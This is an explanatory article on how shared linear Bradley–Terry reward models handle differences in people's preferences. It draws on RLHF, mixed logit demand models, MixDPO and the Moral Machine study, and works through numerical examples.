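# Shared linear reward models and the differences between people's preferences

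## What a shared linear reward model assumes

A linear reward model is a formula for predicting which of two things people will prefer. It describes each thing by a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. It predicts that people will prefer the thing with the higher score. Economists use such formulas to study what households buy. AI developers use them to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and further training steers the language model towards high-scoring responses. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

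The comparisons usually come from many people, and developers usually fit one set of weights to all of them. This does little harm if everyone wants roughly the same thing, but if people's preferences differ, the shared weights may describe nobody's preferences well. The formula's assumptions determine how serious this problem is and whether giving each person their own weights would fix it.

### From features to predicted choices

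Let x stand for an item, such as a product, a patient profile, or a response to a prompt. Its feature vector φ(x) is the list of numbers that describes it. The weight vector w holds one number per feature, which gives how much that feature counts and in which direction. The score is the weighted sum:

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

A linear reward model might score a chatbot's answer on two features, its length in hundreds of words (weight −0.2) and the number of examples in it (weight +0.8). An answer of 300 words with two examples scores −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0. An answer of 100 words with no examples scores −0.2.

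Scores alone give only an order. To turn them into choice rates, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that someone chooses a over b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(w·(φ(a) − φ(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. The scores of the two answers above differ by 1.2, so the model predicts that someone picks the longer one with probability σ(1.2), or 77%.

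*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the rule to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the rule in 1952. The closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces the logistic curve with the normal one. In practice the two models usually give very similar fits, so the exact shape of the curve rarely matters.

The original Bradley-Terry model had no features and estimated a separate strength for each chess player from game results. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains why this approach doesn't work for training reward models. LLM Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between language models, had about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, enough to estimate a separate score for each. In a reward model's training set, each response typically appears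 in only one pair, so there are about half as many comparisons as responses, too few to score each response separately. Features solve this problem because a weight learned from some responses applies to all the others.

Fitting w means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), known as the logistic loss, and the fit minimises the total. In the example, the penalty is 0.26 if the annotator (the person who makes the comparison) picks the longer answer and 1.46 if she picks the shorter one. With a linear score, this is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each choice pulls the weights towards the features of the chosen item, in proportion to the probability that the current weights gave to the other choice. When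 annotators disagree, their choices pull in opposing directions, and the weights settle where the pulls balance. The loss does not depend on who made which choice.

Because only differences enter the formula, anything that takes the same value for both items cancels out. Liu and colleagues point this out for a constant added to every score, but it also applies to an annotator's traits. An annotator's age is the same for both responses, so adding it to the feature vector changes no predictions. Age can matter only by changing the weight on a feature that differs between the responses, and then the weights are no longer the same for everyone.

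### The last layer of a language model

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it predicts the next word. Developers build a reward model by replacing the layer that predicts words with a linear map from the embedding to a single number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) started training from a random linear function of the final embedding, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still gives a linear projection as the standard design. The embedding serves as φ(x) and the linear map as w. The feature vector is very long, with 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues.

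A reward model is strictly linear if developers freeze the embedding and fit only the last layer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats reward models this way to justify a linear analysis of reward learning. In practice, however, developers commonly train the whole network along with the linear layer, as in the reward models studied in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). For that reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed-embedding model as a special case that is convenient to analyze.

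With a fixed embedding, the loss is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global, and theorems about weighted sums apply directly. If the embedding is trained too, the score is still a weighted sum, but the features now depend on the comparisons used in training. Results that assume fixed features then hold only approximately or need a separate proof.

Training the embedding also relaxes some assumptions but not others. The network takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it can learn that examples improve a maths explanation and spoil a letter of condolence. It cannot learn that one annotator likes examples and another dislikes them, because it has no information about the annotator unless the prompt happens to reveal who is asking. A larger network with the same inputs would still apply one reward function to everyone. The implicit reward models that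 Razin and colleagues compare with explicit ones also apply one function to everyone. They compute the reward from how much more probable a response is under the trained language model than under a reference model, and developers fit them with the same loss to the same pooled answers.

### Four assumptions in one formula

The linear Bradley–Terry model makes at least four assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold. Discussions of reward models often group them together as "the Bradley–Terry assumption". A doctor who compares chatbot answers can illustrate all four.

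The score is a weighted sum, so each extra example in an answer adds the same amount, however many the answer already has and however long it is. If the doctor likes two examples and finds a fifth tiresome, no weight on the number of examples will fit her choices. This is often the easiest failure to fix, because the formula only has to be linear in the weights, not in the raw description. Adding the square of the number of examples as another feature would fix it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the features can be arbitrarily complex functions of the text.

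A shared linear reward model uses the same weights for everyone. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this the preference homogeneity assumption. Halpern and colleagues explain that it implies annotators are interchangeable and any conflict between two of them is noise around a common truth. But a doctor may want a detailed answer where her patient wants a short one, and if they consistently disagree in this way, the difference is preference heterogeneity, not error. Adding features of the response can't help the model represent this difference, because the doctor and the patient are looking at the same response.

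The model assumes that the weights are the same for all items and prompts. But a doctor may want a detailed answer about a drug interaction and a one-word answer about the capital of Peru. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) connects such changes in weights with circular choices, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different attribute dominates each comparison. A single person can make circular choices, so they are distinct from disagreement between people. Some models relax both the assumption that weights are the same across prompts and the assumption that they are the same across people. *MiCRo* (2025), for example, describes the population as a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each subpopulation, in proportions that depend on the prompt. If such a mixture fits better than a single reward, the improvement alone does not show whether it came from differences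 between people or between prompts.

The model assumes that an annotator's answers are stable apart from logistic noise. She should give the same answer to the same pair on Monday and on Friday, except for random slips whose frequency depends only on the difference in scores. Real annotators vary in care and expertise. A common remedy, which Liu and colleagues review, is to multiply the score difference by a reliability number β for each annotator. In a linear model, β rescales the whole weight vector w. A careless annotator has a shorter vector that points the same way, so a positive β cannot turn a liking into a dislike. At β = 0, she chooses at random. Her choices reveal only the product of β and w, so weak preferences look the same as careless answers.

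Attention can also vary between pairs instead of between people. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in this case, no set of scores in general fits the answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit can reverse the order that people would give on full consideration. If annotators pay equal attention to every pair, only the scale of the scores changes.

### A population split 60 to 40

To isolate the error caused by assuming common weights, suppose the other three assumptions hold exactly. Items have one feature. Sixty per cent of people have a weight of +2 on it and 40% have −2, and each person answers with the usual logistic noise.

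If everyone chooses between two items whose feature values differ by 1, someone in the larger group picks the item with the higher value with probability σ(2), or 88.1%, and someone in the smaller group does so with probability σ(−2), or 11.9%. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 11.9% = 57.6%. The single weight that gives this rate is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.576/0.424), which is 0.31. At a difference of 2, the two groups pick the higher item 98.2% and 1.8% of the time, so the pooled rate is 59.6% and the single weight that gives it is 0.20. The average weight in the population is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which is larger than both.

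| Feature difference | Pooled choice of the higher item | Single weight that gives this rate | Choice rate if everyone had the average weight, 0.4 | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.0% | 0.40 | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 0.31 | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 0.20 | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.08 | 88.1% | over 99.9% |

This happens because the logistic curve bends. Near zero the curve is almost straight, so averaging people's choice rates is almost the same as averaging their weights. Further out the curve flattens, and each person almost always chooses the item they prefer. The pooled rate is then roughly the share of people who prefer that item, which stays at 60% however far apart the items are. The implied weight therefore shrinks towards zero, although nobody's preferences have weakened. Shirali and colleagues give the general form, in which the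 population's choice rate is the average of the individual logistic curves and only approximately equals the logistic curve of the average difference in reward.

Medical statisticians know a related effect. *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* explains that the coefficients for a whole population and for the groups within it are the same in linear regression but differ in logistic regression.

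The same article adds that when groups differ only in their baseline rates, the population coefficients lie closer to zero. The pull towards zero also occurs in the 60/40 population, where the groups differ in the weight itself.

A developer who pools both kinds of pair gets a weight between the two that would fit each kind separately. With equal numbers of pairs at differences of 1 and 2, the logistic loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.22, which predicts rates of 55.4% and 60.7%, while the true rates are 57.6% and 59.6%. A different mix of pairs would give a different weight, and more data would not remove the errors.

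Dropping the features and giving each item a free score would not make a Bradley–Terry model fit these choices either. Hamilton and colleagues describe a condition that any Bradley–Terry scores must meet, which is that the odds of i over j, times the odds of j over k, must equal the odds of i over k. Take three items with feature values 0, 1 and 2. The odds for each single step here are 1.36, so the odds for the double step should be 1.36 × 1.36 = 1.85, a choice rate of 65%. The actual odds are 1.48, a choice rate of 60%. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model. But a violation of the condition does not establish that people's preferences differ, because the uneven attention described in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* can also cause one among people who all want the same thing.

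A shared model loses more predictive accuracy than the error in its weight might suggest. Barreto and colleagues present this as a guessing game in which a player must name the item a user prefers. A player who doesn't know who the user is can do no better than follow the majority, and at a difference of 1 is right 57.6% of the time. A player who knows the user's identity and weight is right 88.1% of the time. The remaining 11.9% is noise that no model can predict. The shared model is therefore wrong 42.4% of the time, and disagreement between people accounts for 30.5 percentage points of that.

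The example is deliberately extreme, because the two groups want opposite things. If 60% had a weight of +2 and the other 40% a weight of +1, everyone would tend to favour the item that scores higher on the feature, and shared and personal weights would both predict 82% of answers correctly. Differences in strength reduce accuracy only when they change which item a person favours. This happens easily with several features. For example, two people who both like examples and dislike length can disagree about a long answer full of examples if they weigh the two features differently.

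### Three meanings of "capturing" differences

Researchers who set out to capture heterogeneous preferences may be after any of three things, and success at one does not bring the others.

One aim is to predict a particular person's choices. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training that the model predicts correctly. Razin and colleagues count a comparison as correct if the chosen response has the higher score, by any margin, and count a tie as half. Personal weights of +0.5 and −0.5 would therefore reach the same 88.1% accuracy in the 60/40 population as the true weights of +2 and −2. High accuracy is good evidence that a model has the direction of people's preferences right, but poor evidence about their strength.

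Another aim is to recover the distribution of weights, here the fact that 60% of people are at +2 and 40% at −2. Estimating how many people a change would please, and how much, requires this distribution. Knowing it does little to help predict a stranger's choice, since the best guess is still right 57.6% of the time. Recovering it also requires more informative data, because a population in which everyone had the same weight of 0.31 would produce the same 57.6% at a difference of 1.

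The last aim is a collective ranking that treats people acceptably, and knowing everyone's weights perfectly is not enough to produce one. With a single feature there are only two strict rankings, higher items first or lower items first, and either one contradicts a large group's preference on every pair. Barreto and colleagues give the example of users split 51% to 49% between two responses. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users unhappy all the time, while sampling in proportion to support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. They conclude that reward models should adapt to the individual, with a separate weight vector for each user, but this does not solve the problem when a group must share one outcome.

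When one ranking has to serve everyone, someone must choose a standard for it. Ge and colleagues take two standards from voting theory. Unanimity requires an item to score higher than another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever such a ranking exists. Shirali and colleagues favour a different standard, the average reward across people. Liu and colleagues put the choice of target before the choice of model, where the target could be an average, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust aggregate.

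These standards can conflict even in the simplest case. Suppose the 40% felt more strongly, with a weight of −4 instead of −2. The majority still prefers higher items, but the average weight is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which puts lower items first. Unanimity does not settle the conflict, because people never all agree on a pair. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit does not reliably follow either the majority or the average. When the compared items differ by 1 on the feature, 53.6% of answers favour the higher item and the fitted weight is positive, but when they differ by 0.1, only 49.0% do and the fitted weight is negative. If each item had its own free score instead of a weighted sum of features, the fit would rank items by their Borda scores. An item's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives, so it also depends on which alternatives the developers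 drew.

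## Letting weights vary between households in choice models

Economists ran into the trouble with shared weights decades before anyone trained a language model, in choices among three or more options. Such choices need a rule that can handle more than two scores. The usual one is the multinomial logit, under which the probability that someone picks item i from a menu C is

P(i from C) = e^(r(i)) / Σ e^(r(j)), where the sum runs over every item j on the menu.

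On a menu of two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A third item brings out a fault that two items hide.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, commuters choose between a car and a red bus with the same travel time, and nothing else affects the score. A logit with shared weights therefore predicts that half the commuters take each. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in its paint. All three options have the same score, so the model now predicts one third each. But a new colour of bus gives drivers no reason to switch, so the car should keep its half and each bus should get a quarter.

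The error arises because the logit fixes the ratio of any two options' choice probabilities at e^(r(i) − r(j)), regardless of which other options are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The car and the red bus started with equal probabilities, so their probabilities must remain equal after the blue bus is added, whatever shared weights the model uses.

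Letting weights differ between people nearly removes the problem. Suppose each option has a feature that equals 1 for a bus and 0 for a car, and half the commuters have a weight of +4 on it and half have −4. When only the car and the red bus are available, each still gets half the commuters. With both buses running, 0.9% of the bus lovers and 96.5% of the car lovers drive, so the car gets 48.7% of all commuters and each bus gets 25.7%. Adding the second bus therefore changes the population's ratio of car to red bus choices, even though each commuter's ratio stays fixed.

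Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the fault. In this divided population, the car, the red bus and the blue bus each beat either of the others half the time. Commuters who don't care how they travel would produce the same results, and equal Bradley–Terry scores fit both populations perfectly. The two populations' choices differ only when all three options are available. Pairwise comparisons can reveal other kinds of disagreement, as they did in the 60/40 population, where the odds rule failed, but a developer who collects only anonymous pairs would miss this one.

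Recording who gave each answer would help tell the two populations apart. When a commuter compares the car with the red bus and with the blue bus, they make the same choice (car or bus) both times 96% of the time in the divided population and half the time in the indifferent one.

### Averaging over a distribution of weights

The random-coefficient logit replaces the single weight vector with a distribution G of weight vectors across the population. The choice probability is the logit probability averaged over that distribution:

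P(i from C) = ∫ [e^(w·φ(i)) / Σ e^(w·φ(j))] dG(w).

G can be a smooth curve, such as a normal distribution for each weight, or a short list of types, each with a share of the population. Economists call the second version a latent class model, and the 60/40 population is an example with two classes. Train notes that the first applications were apparently models of car demand in 1980.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit models can approximate almost any random utility model. A random utility model assumes only that each person picks the option with the highest score, and it lets scores differ between people in any way. For any such model and any tolerance, some mixed logit gives choice probabilities within that tolerance on every menu. The result holds under mild conditions, which are that scores are bounded and continuous, ties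 have zero probability, and menus have a maximum size.

The proof replaces each person's true score with a polynomial in the attributes of the item and the person. A polynomial is a weighted sum of powers and products, so differences in people's scores become differences in their weights. The last step adds a small amount of logit noise. McFadden and Train point out that the theorem doesn't show how many terms a good approximation needs, and that the data may not determine the model's parameters.

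Researchers often omit the polynomial terms and apply random weights to the original attributes alone. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses "random coefficients logit" only for this linear version and "mixed logit" for mixtures over any score functions, but many economists use the names interchangeably.

The linear version can approximate far less. Suppose the only feature is the number of examples in a chatbot's answer, and people choose among answers with zero, two and four examples. With weight w, the scores are 0, 2w and 4w. The middle score is always the average of the other two, so no weight ranks the two-example answer first, and the logit never gives that answer a probability above one third. Averaging over people with different weights cannot raise the probability above one third either, even if everyone likes two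 examples best. Adding the square of the number of examples as a second feature removes this limit.

Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, found that a random-coefficient model can approximate every random utility model on a set of items only if no item's feature vector is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to one. In general, this means that the number of features must be at least the number of items minus one. When this condition fails, the model cannot approximate the choices of some populations, even if each item also gets its own constant, shared by everyone.

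They applied the test to a survey of fishing trips with four sites and two features, price and quality, but the condition requires three. Half of the possible rankings of the sites could not be approximated closely. For some of them, the best linear model missed the true choice probabilities by more than 70 percentage points. These are worst cases, in which everyone in the population has the same hard-to-approximate ranking, so they don't measure the model's error on the anglers' real choices.

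By the same count, the 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2's embedding are enough to represent any set of rankings of up to 769 responses, if the embeddings meet the condition. A reward model has to score many more responses than that.

Sandomirskiy and colleagues argue for the linear version with the example of a rideshare driver who chooses between trips that differ in revenue, time, fuel and mileage. If the driver makes two unrelated decisions, an analyst should predict the same choice probabilities for the first whether or not the model includes the second. They prove that only random-coefficient logits with linear scores meet this requirement while also favouring better outcomes and responding smoothly to small changes. The main version of the theorem assumes that outcomes add up across decisions, as money and hours do. It is less clear what adding the embeddings of two chatbot answers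 would mean.

### Estimating the distribution and placing a person in it

Fitting the model means estimating the distribution, for example a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The integral usually has no exact formula, so researchers simulate it. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, Revelt and Train (1999) draw many weight vectors from a trial distribution. For each draw, they compute the probability of one person's whole series of choices by multiplying the logit probabilities. The average of these products over all draws is the simulated probability of that person's record. They then adjust the distribution until everyone's records in the sample are jointly as probable as possible.

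The model multiplies each person's choice probabilities before averaging across people because a person keeps the same weights from one choice to the next. Repeated choices therefore provide information that single choices don't. With single choices at a feature difference of 1, we cannot distinguish the 60/40 population from one that shares a weight of 0.31. If each person chooses twice, 47.1% of the divided population pick the higher item both times, compared with 33.2% if everyone shared the weight. It is harder to determine how many choices per person we would need to recover the whole distribution of weights.

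Once the distribution is known, Bayes' rule gives the likely weights of a particular person:

probability of w given the choices = (probability of the choices given w) × (share of the population with w) / (average probability of the choices).

A stranger from the 60/40 population has a 60% chance of having the positive weight before she makes any choices. That chance rises to 91.7% after she picks the higher item once and to 98.8% after she does so twice. With a continuous distribution, the researcher reuses the simulated draws and counts more heavily those that make the person's choices more probable.

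Revelt and Train tested this step on simulated customers whose weights they knew. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each choice offered three options. When every customer was assigned the population mean, the estimates were off by 0.8 on average. The average error fell to about 0.72 with one observed choice per customer, about 0.45 with ten, and about 0.25 with fifty. These estimates used the true population distribution, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate.

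### How households chose an electricity supplier

Revelt and Train then used a survey of 361 residential electricity customers. Each customer faced 8 to 12 choices between four hypothetical suppliers, which differed in price, contract length and type of company. Some suppliers charged a fixed price. Others charged 11 cents per kilowatt-hour by day and 5 cents by night, or a rate that changed with the season. Revelt and Train set aside each customer's last choice to test the model and fitted it to the rest.

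They gave everyone the same weight on price, −0.86 per cent, partly because models in which every weight varies tend to be unstable. Dividing another weight by the size of the price weight converts it into cents per kilowatt-hour. With normal distributions for the other weights, the estimates were:

| Feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation across customers | Mean value, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
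| Each extra year of contract | −0.18 | 0.38 | −0.2 |
| Local utility instead of an unfamiliar company | 2.10 | 1.56 | 2.4 |
| Another well-known company instead of an unfamiliar one | 1.52 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| Day and night rates | −8.29 | 2.57 | −9.7 |
| Seasonal rates | −8.53 | 2.13 | −9.9 |

The last two values are large because the model includes no separate price for those plans. The average customer treated day and night rates like a fixed price of 9.7 cents.

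Every standard deviation in the table is more than nine times its standard error, which is strong evidence against a single shared weight vector. For contract length, the standard deviation is twice the size of the mean, so customers differ in whether they like long contracts as well as in how strongly they feel. In *Exercise 3* of Train and Croissant (2026), a fit to all 4,308 choices implies that about 71% of customers dislike long contracts. The others presumably value the protection against price rises. A supplier who knew only the average weight would conclude that customers want short contracts and would overlook the more than a quarter who prefer long ones.

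The weights are also correlated across households. Train and Croissant estimate a correlation of 0.88 between the weights on a local utility and on a well-known company, and their tests clearly reject a model with independent weights. Both weights may largely reflect a single dislike of unfamiliar companies.

The evidence that weights vary between customers is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of distribution. Revelt and Train tried four combinations of shapes and got similar averages but different shares of customers with extreme tastes. With normal distributions, about a third of customers would consider the day and night plan worse than a fixed price of 11 cents, which is the plan's highest price. Some people may dislike variable prices for their own sake, but Revelt and Train consider the spread unreasonably large. The best-fitting version used lognormal distributions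 for the weights on the two variable-rate plans, which rules out positive weights on them.

The test on the last choice used that version. With only the population distribution, the model gave the supplier that the customer chose an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four. Using the customer's earlier choices raised the average to 0.50. The probability rose for 260 customers, by an average of 0.26, and fell for the other 101, by an average of 0.12. Revelt and Train suggest that some last choices involved trade-offs that the earlier ones had not covered, and that some customers cared about attributes the model left out because they did not matter to the population as a whole.

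The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 comes from learning where each customer falls in the distribution of weights. It does not measure the gain from replacing shared weights, because the weights already vary in the model that scores 0.35, and Revelt and Train do not report how well a model with shared weights fits. A company can obtain the rise only for customers whose past choices it has recorded.

### MixDPO and the strength of preferences

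Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, brought the mixed logit into language-model training. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons through an implicit reward, computed from the model's own probabilities, instead of a separate reward model. If the chosen response's reward exceeds the other's by Δ, DPO gives the choice a probability of σ(βΔ), with the same β for every comparison, often 0.1. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and averages:

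P(chosen over rejected) = average of σ(βΔ) over the distribution of β.

Training fits the distribution, either a lognormal or a gamma, together with the language model. Both distributions allow only positive values of β.

MixDPO borrows only a small part of the random-coefficient logit. Only one number, β, varies, and it multiplies a reward that everyone shares. Like an annotator's reliability number, a positive β cannot reverse a preference, so the model predicts that every annotator is more likely to choose the response with the higher reward. It could not represent the customers who prefer long contracts. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared notion of quality, and leave out disagreement about what quality is. Their loss also averages over β separately for each comparison, so it does not use information about which answers came from the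 same annotator.

They trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM and Community Alignment deliberately include people with different values, while Anthropic HH concerns helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of a version not yet trained on preferences. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won.

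| Training data and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia. The same version lost 11 points on Anthropic HH with Pythia and almost 17 with Llama. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, but its only statistically significant gain was on PRISM with Pythia. Imai and colleagues argue that the method helps most where preferences are diverse and reduces to ordinary DPO where they are not. The losses on Anthropic HH don't fit the claim about reducing to DPO, because the gamma version should then have matched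 DPO there.

The gains may also have causes other than diversity. When the model strongly favours the response an annotator rejected, DPO's penalty grows in proportion to the gap in reward. Under the gamma version, it eventually grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so mislabelled and disputed pairs have less influence on training. That could help even if all the annotators had the same preferences. A single judge also decided every win, so the win rates cannot show whether people with different preferences were each better served.

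A second measure addresses that question more directly. Imai and colleagues measured how much more probable the trained model made the annotator's preferred response on held-out PRISM comparisons. With Pythia, both versions of MixDPO produced a larger margin than DPO across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. But a larger average margin does not imply higher held-out accuracy, since it can come from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

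Imai and colleagues also propose the fitted variance of β as a measure of how diverse a dataset's preferences are. It fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets, as they expected. But annotators who all agreed with one another could also produce a high variance if they found some pairs much easier to judge than others.

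## Averaging 1.3 million weight vectors in the Moral Machine

An electricity company can use a customer's past choices to offer her a plan that suits her, but when a self-driving car's brakes fail, everyone involved shares the outcome, so the car can't suit each person separately. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed fitting a weight vector to each person and using the average of all the vectors to make decisions. As the 60/40 population showed, this differs from fitting one model to pooled answers.

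### From dilemmas to one weight vector

The data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups should die. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The groups are made up of 20 types of character, including pregnant women, male athletes, elderly men and dogs. Some dilemmas test a single contrast, such as young people against old people, while others mix the characters at random. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes the whole dataset as roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

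Each item is a possible outcome, and its features describe the group that would die. Twenty features count the victims of each character type. Two more record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues added the total number of victims, which makes 23 features. The total is the sum of the 20 counts, so only 22 weights can vary freely.

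They used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which a person's score for an outcome is the weighted sum plus normally distributed noise with a variance of ½. The probability that person i chooses outcome a over outcome b is then

P(a over b) = Φ(wᵢ·(φ(a) − φ(b))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For each person, they looked for the weights that made that person's answers most probable. They then averaged the 1.3 million vectors to get w̄. In a new dilemma, the system picks the outcome with the highest score w̄·φ(x). The averaging takes place in advance because a car would have only a split second to decide. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system as a last resort, for cases where no technical manoeuvre avoids the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

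### The case for the average

For one purpose, averaging loses nothing. Because each score is a weighted sum,

average over people of wᵢ·φ(x) = w̄·φ(x).

The average weights give every outcome exactly the average of people's scores for it. If the aim is to maximise average utility, a single shared vector does as well as 1.3 million personal ones, however much people disagree. This depends on the scores being linear in the weights. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks, for example, does not generally average their outputs.

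Noothigattu and colleagues justify the average with a proposition about noisy scores. They look for the single weight vector whose noisy scores are closest to the average of everyone's noisy scores, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In their proof, the divergence depends on the chosen vector w only through the squared difference between w·φ(x) and w̄·φ(x), so it is smallest at w = w̄, for the same reason that the identity holds.

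The identity doesn't establish whether different people's scores are on the same scale. Suppose Ana's weights are −3 for each child who dies and −1 for each adult, and Ben's are both −1. The car must kill either one child or two adults. Ana scores these outcomes −3 and −2, so she would spare the child. Ben scores them −1 and −2, so he would spare the adults. The average weights are −2 and −1, so the outcomes tie. If we multiply Ben's weights by three, he still prefers to spare the adults, but the average weights become −3 and −2, and the car spares the adults.

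We cannot tell from Ben's choices whether he has strong preferences or answers carefully, because both produce the same pattern of choices. Treating the average score as average welfare assumes that a unit of score represents the same amount of welfare for Ana as for Ben.

Average utility can also conflict with a majority vote, as it did in the 60/40 population once the smaller group felt more strongly. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a theorem about voting, but it concerns the averaged model. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. The theorem shows that if the rankings come from a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality voting and the Borda count both meet these conditions.

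In an electorate generated by one model, everyone has the same weights and people differ only through noise. The theorem therefore shows that voting rules agree once averaging has removed the lasting differences between people, but not that they would agree on the original population.

### What the accuracy test compared

Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen together in a new dilemma, so Noothigattu and colleagues could not check the system's decisions directly. They checked only the averaging step. For each of 3,000 test cases, they repeatedly drew a person at random and then a ranking from that person's fitted model, and used the Borda count to find the winner. The averaged model's choice matched this winner in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and in 95.1% of cases with ten.

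With two outcomes, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the averaged model nearly always agreed with the majority of the fitted models. Both sides of the comparison used the same fitted vectors, so the test could give a high score even if those vectors described people badly.

A high score is also easy to reach when people agree. If nearly everyone would rather save five people than one, an average and a majority vote will both result in saving the five. The test does not separate such cases from those where people are divided.

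Noothigattu and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew everyone's true weights. With ten features and five outcomes, the averaged model picked the same winner as the Borda count in up to 93.9% of cases. But they drew the simulated people's weights from a normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric around its mean, the majority prefers whichever of two outcomes the average weights favour, which leaves little room for averaging and majority voting to disagree. A harder test would have included a large group with mild preferences and a small group with strong opposing ones.

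### Fourteen answers per person

Another set of simulations tested how well individual models could be fitted. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the winner of a Borda count based on 20 people's true weights with the winner based on weights estimated from those people's answers. The table shows how often the two winners matched when there were five outcomes.

| Comparisons per person | 10 features | 20 features |
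|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84.3% | 74.6% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 88.2% |

The Moral Machine has 23 features but only about 14 comparisons per person, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few to model individuals accurately. They expect much of the error to cancel out across people. The simulations partly support this expectation. With ten features and 30 comparisons, increasing the number of people from 20 to 40 raised the match from 84.3% to 89.3%.

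Some of the error will not cancel, however. With 14 answers and 22 free weights, some weight vector will usually reproduce every answer. Doubling the length of that vector makes the answers more probable, so the best fit has no finite length. The length of the fitted vector then depends on when the software stops searching, unless the method penalises long vectors, and Noothigattu and colleagues describe no such penalty. Since longer vectors count for more in the average, some people could gain influence for reasons unrelated to how much they care.

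The most direct remedy is to ask each person more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted about 90% of choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead restricts the Moral Machine data to people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. That leaves enough answers for each person, but someone who completes eight or more sessions may not be a typical visitor.

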